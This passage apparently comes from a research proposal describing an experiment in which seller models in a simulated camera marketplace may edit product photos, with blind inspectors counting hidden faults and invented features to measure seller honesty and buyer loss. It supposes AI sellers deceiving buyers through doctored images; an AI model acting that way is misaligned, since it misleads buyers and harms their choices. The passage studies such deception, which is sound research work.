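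The researchers would need to separate flattering edits from false ones. They could run three versions of the market. In the first, sellers could only choose among the genuine photographs; in the second, they could also change the lighting and background; in the third, they could edit anything. Inspectors would count the hidden faults and invented features in each picture without knowing which seller had made it. The researchers could then measure each seller's honesty by comparing the seller's pictures with the photographs the seller received, and the buyer's loss by comparing the value of the chosen camera with that of the best one available.

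The test should also include mixed groups of seller models, buyers who remember bad purchases, and a version in which the marketplace shows its own plain photograph beside the seller's pictures. If buyers in that version kept choosing well while buyers in the others chose worse over time, the result would support showing platform records for goods that a marketplace can inspect. The marketplace never handles a camera sold by a private seller, so the agent would still have to ask that seller for a new photograph.
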